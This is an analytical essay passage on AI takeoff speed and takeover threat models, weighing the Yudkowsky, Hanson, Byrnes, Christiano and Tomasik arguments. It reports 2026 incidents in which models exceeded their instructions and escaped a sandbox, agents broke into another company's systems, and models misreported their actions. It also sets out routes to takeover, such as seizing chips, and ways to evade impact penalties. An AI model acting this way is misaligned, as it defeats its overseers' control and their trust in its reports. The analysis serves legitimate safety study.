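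The time a constraint takes to build matters more than its length. If two projects are level and one spends six months on a constraint that the other leaves out, the unconstrained system will be finished first, even if the constraint is only ten lines long. Yudkowsky made a related point in a comment during his debate with Hanson, writing that competitors who somehow manage not to want a superior position will probably not achieve one (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

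Training is closer to the coin-tossing search than ordinary programming is, because an automatic process chooses the weights. There is some evidence that this process favours simple functions, so a goal that took less information to represent might have an advantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training. He thought a simpler goal would probably reduce the total information a network has to store only very slightly.

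### The case for a long constraint

The main reason to think that a short general program would seize control is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps are useful for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later gave it this name. Money, computing power and continued operation help an agent whether its goal is to cure a disease or collect stamps. Nothing in the delivery planner's code marks servers as valuable. The planner rents them because the plan that includes them scores highest. Programmers therefore need extra code to forbid acquiring resources, but not to cause it. Premise 2 depends on this difference, which the inequality leaves out.

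Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot stands at a fork, with one room on the left and a corridor to three more on the right. It will stay for good in whichever room it enters. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite, going right is best in three cases out of four, because that keeps more options open. Being switched off is like entering the single room. The theorem covers environments with this kind of symmetry and agents that plan perfectly.

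The theorem is weaker evidence about real systems, because developers don't choose goals at random and trained networks don't plan perfectly. Turner himself later warned against using it to predict what trained networks will do. Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a system that pursues long-term goals and can act in many ways. A planner that scores only today's deliveries gains little from a data centre that will be ready next year, and Horne's chess program can only make chess moves, so it can't acquire a server. Developers want an autonomous worker to have both long-term goals and a wide range of actions.

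Yudkowsky's second reason is that no short formula captures everything people care about, which he calls the complexity of value. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device that makes any stated outcome come true, with no regard for how. Its owner sees his mother trapped in a burning building and wishes for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, then that she must be uninjured, but each new condition leaves out something else he cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the device already shares the wisher's values.

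That supports a long constraint if the system will run the world on our behalf, but an assistant that leaves people in charge may need a much shorter one. Its constraint doesn't have to specify why boredom is bad or how to weigh freedom against comfort, as long as it stops the assistant from taking those decisions away from us.

Several researchers have tried to define low impact without a full account of human values. A simple version penalises any difference between the world with the AI and the world without it. But almost everything an AI does has side effects, and after a few months even a small action may have changed the weather. The penalty also depends on which differences count. If it covers every change, an AI that cured a patient who would otherwise have died would reduce its penalty by killing the patient afterwards.

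Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tried another measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave the agent some additional goals and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form,

adjusted score = score − λ × total change in ability to achieve the other goals

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 0.5. Adding a night shift scores 75 and changes the planner's ability on three other goals by 1, 0 and 2, a total of 3, so its adjusted score is 73.5. Paying the contractor scores 89, but 10,000 servers would help with almost anything, and the changes are 40, 35 and 50. That plan's adjusted score is 26.5. The planner avoids gaining power even though no one has defined power or mentioned servers.

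The penalty takes only a few lines of code. It worked in small grid worlds, and a follow-up the same year found that, with a single randomly generated extra goal, it also reduced side effects in a larger game. Critics have pointed out that an agent might evade the penalty by building a second agent to gain power for it, while its own measured abilities hardly changed. A high λ would also discourage large benefits, such as ending a disease. Low impact may have a short definition, but nobody has shown that such a definition would hold for a system much more capable than its designers.

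### The case for a short constraint

A definition of "control" may be very long when written from scratch, but a general system has to learn a great deal about people and institutions anyway. The relevant measure is then conditional description length, the length of the shortest program that produces something given information already available. For example, a book may contain 8 million bits, but someone in a library of 40 million books can identify it by its catalogue position, which takes only 26 bits. Similarly, a short sentence might be enough to pick out "do not gain control of more computing power" for a system that already knows what this means. Only that sentence would count toward code length, which excludes what the system learns from data.

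Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch, made a similar argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated writing a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as a person would as a major difficulty. Barnett observed that GPT-4 could read a description of an outcome and judge it about as well as most people. A programmer could call GPT-4 and use its answer as the function's output, so he concluded that this part of the problem was easier than they had expected.

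Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never doubted that a powerful AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Barnett had already separated specifying human values from making an AI act on them, and claimed progress only on the first. Critics also questioned whether GPT-4's judgement would remain reliable if a much stronger system searched for outcomes that GPT-4 would mistakenly rate highly.

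Barnett seems right about length. The rule can be short, and so can the training program that teaches a model to follow it. But a rule does not constrain a model that can state it and then ignore it. A similar but wrong rule may be just as short. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, distinguished a system that reports what is true from one that reports what its human overseers would believe. Training rewards both equally as long as the overseers are right, so the difference appears only when something fools them.

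The argument also depends on the kind of AI. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, while a brain-like AI would learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Its builders couldn't point to the concept of control at the start, because the AI wouldn't have formed it yet. If they waited until it had, the AI would already be pursuing whatever goals they had given it first.

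Early experience with language models suggested that constraints also took little compute. To train InstructGPT (2022), an early language model that followed instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts. It trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusted the main model to score well on those predictions. For the largest model, the two main stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train the original GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

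Training after the initial stage has grown a lot since then. DeepSeek wrote in late 2025 that later training for its V3.2 model cost more than 10 percent as much as the initial training, and xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, on the scale of the initial training. Most of this later training was meant to make the models better at reasoning and long tasks, so its size doesn't show how much training the constraints require. Training for constraints is also harder to separate from training for ability now. OpenAI wrote that its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, extended from choosing data for initial training to grading answers in reinforcement learning.

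### Tools and agents

Another proposal would remove the need for a permission rule by building a system that doesn't act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of Yudkowsky's organisation. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool, in his account, does the same calculation but displays the result, along with alternatives and likely consequences. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it.

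In code, the difference is one step at the end, and there is no obvious reason why "display" should take more characters than "execute". If Karnofsky was right, premise 2 is wrong, or at least the difference in code length is close to zero. Yudkowsky replied that a plan for a hard problem may be too complicated for a person to check. A user's approval offers little protection if the user doesn't understand the plan. The tool also has to choose which consequences to mention, and choosing well requires some of the understanding of human values that Yudkowsky thought was hard to provide.

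Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will outcompete tools because a system that needs a person to approve every trade or server setting can go no faster than that person, and customers will pay more for one that acts alone. He also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools by learning more from the same resources, since they can choose for themselves which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

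If Gwern is right, a tool need not take more code than an agent, but it will be less capable, and making up the difference takes more code, more compute or more human work. Developments since 2016 fit his economic prediction fairly well. The leading companies now compete to sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, although tools haven't disappeared and a great many people use chatbots only for advice. The companies have also had difficulty keeping those agents within limits.

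### What constraints cost in 2026

One of those difficulties came from an instruction to post results in only one place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's rules ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so, although its test environment should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and they used it in several record-breaking entries.

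The instruction was one short phrase, but getting the model to obey such instructions reliably took much more work. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has checked it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

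Part of the problem was that OpenAI's models had been worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Training them to remember made them behave better and presumably made them more useful too, so some constraints don't reduce competence.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a trade-off. OpenAI had reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, kept to its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but that it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests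 it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model's results as similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But 6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So the models' behaviour improved with GPT-6 Astra, worsened with 6.1 and mostly recovered with 6.2, while their capability rose throughout. Four models from one company are too few to show a trend.

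Other safeguards also delayed OpenAI's work. In July, its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that a spokesperson said this delayed GPT-6 Astra by "a certain number of weeks". After a later incident, the company again paused training for its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reported that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access may need almost no code, but it also removes something the models could use.

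These delays amount to weeks or a couple of months. They could decide a race between companies that are almost level, but they would hardly matter to a developer with a year's lead. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and it concerns models that went beyond their instructions, not models that tried to take over the world. Preventing a takeover by a far more capable system could take much more work. The evidence still supports a modest version of premise 2, in which the constraint is short to state but takes additional work to enforce.

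### What a takeover needs besides code

Whether a program could take over the world depends on more than its code, because the same program may be harmless on a laptop and dangerous in a data centre. To take over, it would need hardware, knowledge that isn't in its code, and a way to get ahead of everyone who might resist it.

J. Storrs Hall, a researcher who has written on AI and nanotechnology, objected that a self-improving AI would have to outpace the entire world economy. He thought that many stories of a hard takeoff are circular, since the AI needs superhuman abilities at the start to improve itself so fast. A new AI that tried to design its own chips, power stations and software would compete with specialists in every field. If it specialised and bought everything else, it would benefit as those products improved, without having to improve them itself.

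The world has roughly 9 million full-time researchers. An AI that did the work of 1,000 of them could dominate a field that employs 500, but it would need about 13 doublings to match the world's research. This would take more than four years at one doubling every four months, and the rest of the world would be improving too, partly by using the AI's services. At one doubling a week, it would take three months. Hall's argument is strong against a system that starts weak and grows at ordinary rates, but much weaker if growth is already extremely fast.

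Trade also spreads the gains, because a winner that buys inputs from other firms makes its suppliers richer. Hanson listed this interdependence among the conditions that narrow the gap between competitors. An AI that followed Hall's advice would make other people wealthier, and they could refuse to sell to it.

Ambitious people usually go into finance, politics or technology instead of plotting world domination in isolation. Tomasik considered two reasons why an AI might act differently. It might think of a strategy that no human has, which he doubted, or it might copy itself across the internet. He took copying more seriously, but noted that a good way to spread is to become a product that many people want to install. The AI would then be selling its services, as Hall recommended, and could attempt a takeover later from a much stronger position.

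The essay *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* questions whether competitors would stay close to one another. If an AI becomes more effective as it controls more computers and factories, the first to reach a given size is likely to grow faster than its rivals. In a simple model, two AI systems have percentage growth rates proportional to their size, and one starts 10 percent larger. By the time the smaller has grown 11-fold, the larger has grown without limit. No real system does that, but the leader would be far ahead long before that point, even though neither system made a sudden jump. The model ignores copying and trade, which both help the smaller system.

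Byrnes disputes the starting conditions that make Hall's argument strong. He guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like AI of human ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. If so, the world might already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these AIs. He expects that they could survive without people after very little preparation, so dependence on human suppliers would not restrain them for long.

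Byrnes also uses the idea of "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken. These include profitable trades that no one has noticed, poorly defended computers and people who are easy to manipulate. The amount available depends on ability, because a market that offers nothing to a human trader may offer a great deal to a far better one. Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous AI arrived. Byrnes answers that even five years of mediocre AIs operating worldwide would leave plenty for a much more capable system, which could outbid or overpower them. The first AI to seize some chips could then use them to seize more.

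This answers Hall if the hardware estimate is right and the jump in ability is large enough. Byrnes bases the estimate on his own view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that confirms it. Acquiring knowledge may take longer than acquiring hardware. Byrnes accepts that a new superintelligence would not know everything, but he expects it to master an unfamiliar subject in about a day by reading and practising. That is plausible for cryptocurrency, his example, because most of what it needs to know is on the internet. To replace the people who run chip factories and power grids, it would also have to learn things nobody has written down, and some of the experiments would take months however fast it could think.

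## Whether a few insights could produce a large jump

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from obscure to superhuman in two years at most, which would leave rivals little time to copy it or catch up. For a short program to bring this about, it would also have to contain few insights (premise 3), and those insights would have to produce a sudden jump (premise 4).

### How many insights a short program contains

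The length of a program limits the number of insights in it. If each insight takes at least ten lines to express, a program of 2,000 lines contains at most 200. But finding 200 insights could take a research field decades.

Karpathy's microgpt fits at least five separate ideas, published over 33 years, into 200 lines. It uses backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error, which became popular in 1986. It also uses attention (2014), which weights earlier letters by their relevance to the next one, and a rule called Adam (2014) for adjusting the weights. Connections that let signals skip a layer date from 2015, and its method of keeping numbers within a manageable range dates from 2019. Researchers also tried many ideas that failed and don't appear in the code.

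Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, makes a similar point in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet reaching their current performance took many years of research.

So premise 3 is a poor guide to the total effort. It is easier to defend for the final stage, when a developer lacks only one insight, however long the others took. Defending premise 4 then requires explaining why that last insight should make such a large difference.

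### Sums and products

Suppose general intelligence has ten components, such as memory, planning and language, and developers have finished nine of them. The effect of finishing the tenth depends on how the components combine.

| How the components combine | 8 finished | 9 finished | 10 finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: each adds the same amount | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Each doubles the total so far | 25% | 50% | 100% |
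| Product: a missing component counts as 0, a finished one as 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If capability is the sum of ten equal components, the last one adds a tenth of the final total. In the middle row, the last step is large, but so was every earlier step, and someone following the trend would have predicted it. Only the product has a discontinuity, because capability stays at zero until the tenth component is added and then jumps to its full level.

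Real components are rarely either absent or perfect. If the tenth component works at 10 percent of its full quality, the product is 10 percent of its maximum and rises as that component improves. A jump then requires developers to turn a bad version into a good one very quickly. Substitutes also make the jump smaller. If a human supervisor can fill in for the missing planning ability at 30 percent of its value, the system already achieves 30 percent of its maximum, and automating the planning only multiplies that by about three.

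A system's success rate can also rise steeply without a key insight. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time completes the whole job in about 35 percent of attempts. At 99 percent a step, it completes the job in about 90 percent. Dozens of small improvements could produce this gain, but a customer who sees only whether the job is finished might mistake them for a breakthrough.

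Human brains have some features of both. People who can't form new memories of events can still talk, reason and use old skills, so losing that component doesn't eliminate every ability, but someone who can't stay awake can do none of these things. The answer probably also depends on the task. Language models were useful for many jobs before they had any memory of earlier conversations, because people supplied what was missing. Running a company without human help is closer to a product, since a system that does everything well except notice its own mistakes may still bankrupt the company. A jump in what AI can do unsupervised is therefore more plausible than a jump in how useful it is.

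Evolution gives some evidence against a pure product. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The same commenter conceded that one innovation might still account for most of the value. Another replied that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers trying to copy the brain would be in that position, but a company improving a system it already sells would not.

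### Bostrom's missing insight

Bostrom considered a case in which one key insight eludes programmers for a long time. He suggested that when someone finds it, AI might jump directly from below human level to far above it.

In the product model, one missing insight could produce a large jump. Suppose a human-level system needs all ten components at a quality of 1. While developers are stuck on the tenth, they raise the other nine to a quality of 2. When the tenth reaches a quality of 1, the product is 2^9, or 512 times the human level. The jump gets larger the longer the insight is missing. But this requires developers to keep improving nine components for years without any benefit, and to have some way of telling that the components are better.

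The best natural example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who are genetically close but differ enormously in achievement. Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 debate that humans have an architectural improvement that matters a lot. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson replied that this looked like a one-time gain from letting people accumulate culture. An AI trained on human writing already has that culture, so it could not make the same gain again.

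Tomasik guesses that even this change was a soft takeoff, because no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. The two lines separated 6 or 7 million years ago, which is roughly 260,000 generations at 25 years each. The example therefore supports the claim that small differences in design can have large effects, but not the claim that those effects arrive in one step.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Once those abilities became useful, evolution could make easy improvements that it had not favoured before. AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they should collect such improvements as they go. This is persuasive if developers know how to aim for the ability they want, but they may not know how until they have the missing insight.

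### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes forecasts that the approach containing the simple core of intelligence will remain obscure for years. Once it does anything impressive that looks related to general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to be only about 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By superintelligence he means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

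He estimates the gap at between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, the first training run to do anything impressive could also be the first to reach superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10^22. At full speed, ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, together perform about 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a little over three weeks. This roughly matches his guess that training to the level of an adult human would take a couple of weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

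One of his reasons is that the new AI would not depend on imitating people, which he thinks naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge. It is hard to reach human-level understanding by learning from scratch, but a system that manages it should be able to keep improving with more training and little extra research. As an example of learning beyond imitation, he cites children who grew up without a grammatical language and invented one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

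Developers have since moved beyond pure imitation by also rewarding language models for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result even if no person has found the answer before. Byrnes doubted in 2025 that this would be enough, but language models' results on difficult benchmarks have risen steeply since then. If he is wrong about how capable language models can become, his new approach may still exist, but it would arrive when very capable AI already exists.

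Byrnes's other main reason is that he can't see what would slow the last stretch before superintelligence. Once an AI works like a human brain, its developers could make it larger, run it faster, make it more curious, and copy it many times. A follower of Christiano might object that developers could do these things earlier, to make up for the AI's weaknesses, so the advantages would be used up by the time it reached human level. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would still require an obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Researchers who got stuck could also consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which should be much easier to use once someone understands the broad outline.

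The reply is logically sound, but being unable to name a bottleneck is weak evidence about a machine nobody has built, because engineers often find out what limits a design only when they run it.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about the common view that language models have improved through a long series of algorithmic changes. If a new approach also needed such a series, 30 person-years would be far too few. The note refers to his February post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which estimates that changes to the core learning method have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the adoption of the design that language models now use. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and adapting the software to new hardware. An AI that needed little data or compute would have less to gain from either.

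Byrnes uses this to support the view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, that researchers working on a method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The opposing view in this older disagreement is that finding all the improvements takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes concludes that researchers would also get the most out of a brain-like method soon after it began to work. He admits that he is not an expert on training language models and that one case is not very strong evidence. Even if he is right, getting close to the limit quickly would produce superintelligence only if the limit is far above human ability.

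### Architecture and details

Hanson objects that for most big systems, the overall architecture matters much less than getting many details right. He had been an AI researcher for nine years, until about 1994, and wrote in his 2014 post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, which Tomasik quotes, that he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought a project that wanted to be much better at learning than everyone else would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team.

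Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology whom Tomasik also quotes, adds that the growth of knowledge forces people to specialise. A project that needs experts in many areas has a minimum size, and a small group will not have the knowledge to lead in all of them unless it hires more experts and so is no longer small.

Tomasik plotted people's views on takeoff against their years of work in commercial software, and those with more experience tended to expect a softer takeoff. He warned that he had mostly chosen people whose views he already knew, that his estimates of their experience were rough, and that practical experience might make people worse at seeing the big picture.

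Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* that one AI design could learn any job without a separate research project for each, just as people do every job with basically one brain design. On this view, Hanson's hundreds of kinds of learning are a single kind applied in different ways.

That is a good answer for jobs that people can learn, but most people still take years to master a profession. An AI could reduce this time by learning a job once and copying the result to other machines. Hanson's experience also predates the methods and computing power that made large neural networks practical. It is reasonable evidence about the software of the 1980s and early 1990s, but weaker evidence about systems that learn most of their details from data.

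The record of language models doesn't clearly favour either man. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports small-scale experiments on important innovations from 2012 to 2023. The experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work attributes most of the improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with compute.

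Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a major IBM operating system, reached a conclusion similar to Hanson's in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He argued that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement within a decade in programmers' productivity or in the reliability or simplicity of software.

Brooks distinguished the essential work of deciding exactly what a program should do from the accidental work caused by imperfect tools. If accidental work takes half of a programmer's time, a tool that removes all of it only doubles output. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes at least nine-tenths of the time. Tomasik thinks this makes it less plausible that an AI could quickly reach superintelligence through a few undiscovered insights.

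Machine learning avoids part of Brooks's limit. Developers didn't have to write down the rules of English for language models, because the models learned them from text. Data and compute replaced work that Brooks would have called essential. Some of that work has returned in another form, since developers now have to collect the data, design the tests and check whether the model learned what they wanted. Brooks was also writing about how fast people can produce software, which doesn't rule out a program that takes years to write and outperforms every earlier one as soon as it is finished.

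### Tomasik's reply to Bostrom

Tomasik divides Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff into six arguments and answers each. The first is that a single missing insight could produce a large jump, and Tomasik asks whether this has much precedent. Neural networks developed in stages, from the simple perceptron to multilayer networks to deep networks. He writes that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning may cut the error rate by about half, which can be worth a lot of money but falls far short of the many orders of magnitude that a hard takeoff needs. He says nuclear weapons might be the closest example of a single step that transformed a country's position, but he suspects they are an outlier.

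Halving the error rate has a larger effect on long jobs. A system that makes a mistake in 2 percent of steps completes a 100-step job without a mistake about 13 percent of the time. If it makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps, that rises to about 37 percent. In general, halving the error rate doubles the length of job a system can finish with the same chance of success. Even so, going from one-hour jobs to thousand-hour jobs would take ten halvings.

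Bostrom also suggested that people might not notice a system's progress until it passed some threshold. Tomasik finds this absurd, because the developers would be watching its performance constantly even if newspapers weren't. He is probably right about developers who have good measurements. But if the contributions of the system's components multiply to produce the ability they want, their tests could show results near zero until the last component works. Outsiders could miss the progress in any case. Byrnes compares the future approach he envisions to probabilistic programming, which has a few enthusiasts and some commercial uses but is ignored by most AI researchers.

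Bostrom also argues that an AI that learned to read well enough could suddenly absorb the whole internet. Tomasik replies that reading ability comes in degrees. An AI that reads like a six-year-old would come before one that reads like a ten-year-old, and developers would already have given the earlier AI the internet. Events since then have supported him. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, and the resulting model could barely keep a story consistent for a page. As later models improved, they were trained on more text.

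Two of the arguments are that once AI reaches human level, investors might pay for far more hardware and many more researchers might join the field. Tomasik expects hardware spending to rise by a factor of 10, or perhaps 50 in an arms race, which would turn one human-level AI into 50. He also thinks the rush would begin well before human level, because companies and armed forces would not ignore a system close to that level. New researchers would need years of experience before they could contribute important ideas. Spending has already grown enormously, though no one has built an AI that can do everything a person can, so less of the increase is left to come after AI reaches human level.

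The fifth argument is recursive self-improvement. Tomasik points out that the world economy also uses its output to improve itself, yet grows exponentially without exploding. He takes the speed of digital minds more seriously. If a human-level AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it could be worth 10,000 engineers, and even a one-time gain of that size might change who holds power.

Finally, Bostrom argued that one project might progress faster than the rest of the world because most of the world's researchers would not be working on that project's system. Tomasik thinks this depends on how many people it takes to make a given amount of progress. His example is Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people built it over roughly four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. Watson therefore took about 60 person-years,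 twice the most that Byrnes allows for getting from a promising system to superintelligence. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Watson's team combined many specialised methods, while Byrnes's researchers would be improving one general method. But the comparison still shows how unusual Byrnes's forecast is.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first and that people will already be using it. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that slightly earlier versions usually exist but doubted that they are only slightly less useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could, but earlier piles had produced little net power. The Wright brothers had built prototypes before their powered aeroplane, but none that flew 80 percent slower.

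A small improvement to the reactor can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself. Suppose each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is 0.9, one neutron leads to a chain of 10, counting itself. If k is 0.99, the chain has 100. At 1 the reaction can continue indefinitely, and above 1 it grows.

The aeroplane gives less support to a hard takeoff. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds and covered about 37 metres. Powered flight arrived suddenly, but aircraft took years to become useful and decades to change how most people travelled. If general AI followed that pattern, it would have a clear moment of invention followed by a long period of improvement. Yudkowsky needs a case in which the first working version is already overwhelming, and the reactor is closer to that than the aeroplane is.

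Byrnes also answers Christiano by arguing that a weak version of the new approach would have to compete with language models, and would struggle to attract money or attention until it could do something they couldn't. The slightly worse version may therefore exist without having any customers. This is a serious objection to the idea that economic impact must give early warning, and it becomes stronger as language models improve. But that improvement also means the new AI would face stronger competitors when it arrived.

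Byrnes also considers the objection that someone would already have found such a profitable idea. He concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more weight where the player usually hits the ball. Nuclear chain reactions are a more doubtful example because they required advances in physics first, but he answers that the next kind of AI may also depend on something people don't yet understand.

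He adds that a solution can be simple and still be hard to find. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof might be elegant, or it might be long and intricate. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but most of them attracted far less money than AI does. The cost of computing better explains why nobody has found this one yet. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one experiment on that scale. But as experiments get cheaper, more people will search,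 and whoever succeeds is more likely to have close rivals.

Greenblatt, who expects a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, argues that the first version of the new approach would be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already being better than people at some tasks. Closing that gap would take between six and seven years at the rate Epoch estimates for language models, where the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Byrnes disputes that this rate reflects real improvements in the learning method, and it might not apply to a new approach. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

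He also questions how quickly a system would pass through the human range. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability among human Go players. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98 percent of the others. He estimates that going from there to 7.5 standard deviations, well beyond the best human, would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that is matching the best people, he expects a slower gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 2 to 7.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

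How long this delays a takeoff depends on how much compute the first human-level AI needs. If it needs one gaming card, a small company can buy 300 of them, but if it needs the largest data centre in the world, nobody will have 300 times as much for years. So Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump depends heavily on his forecast of low compute. He expects researchers to make the method efficient while it is still obscure, because they would rather spend a few months speeding it up than wait a year for each training run. An obscure project would also struggle to get access to a giant data centre. But once the method showed promise, the companies that own data centres would have a strong reason to try it on a large scale.

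Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether developers could combine the new approach with imitation of human text. Greenblatt thinks they could, and that this would produce useful systems earlier and make the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes expects imitation to interfere with the new approach. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat the remark in similar situations. Greenblatt replies that language models learn more than this, since training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better in many other contexts. He adds that developers need only find some way to use the data, whether or not the brain's own method could use it.

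In the same exchange, Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his new approach to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this would imply language models already doing a substantial share of human work before the new approach overtook the best people, over a year or two and with vast amounts of compute. That would be fast, but very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world.

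Byrnes also replied to the commenter who had argued that each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. He wrote that a brain-like AI without the essential parts would not do anything impressive. The commenter answered that this didn't explain why most of the work should come before the AI becomes impressive and so little after. If the brain relies on 20 innovations, the first few might produce an AI that is very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take a long time. Byrnes and his critics in effect disagree about whether an AI needs all the essential parts before it can do much, or gains some capability from each one.

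### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a rare case where Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over the same result. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, had one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Both fed into a search that tried possible continuations. Yudkowsky describes the new version as having a single network for choosing moves and no hand-designed features of the game. Its training also did not start from human experts' games.

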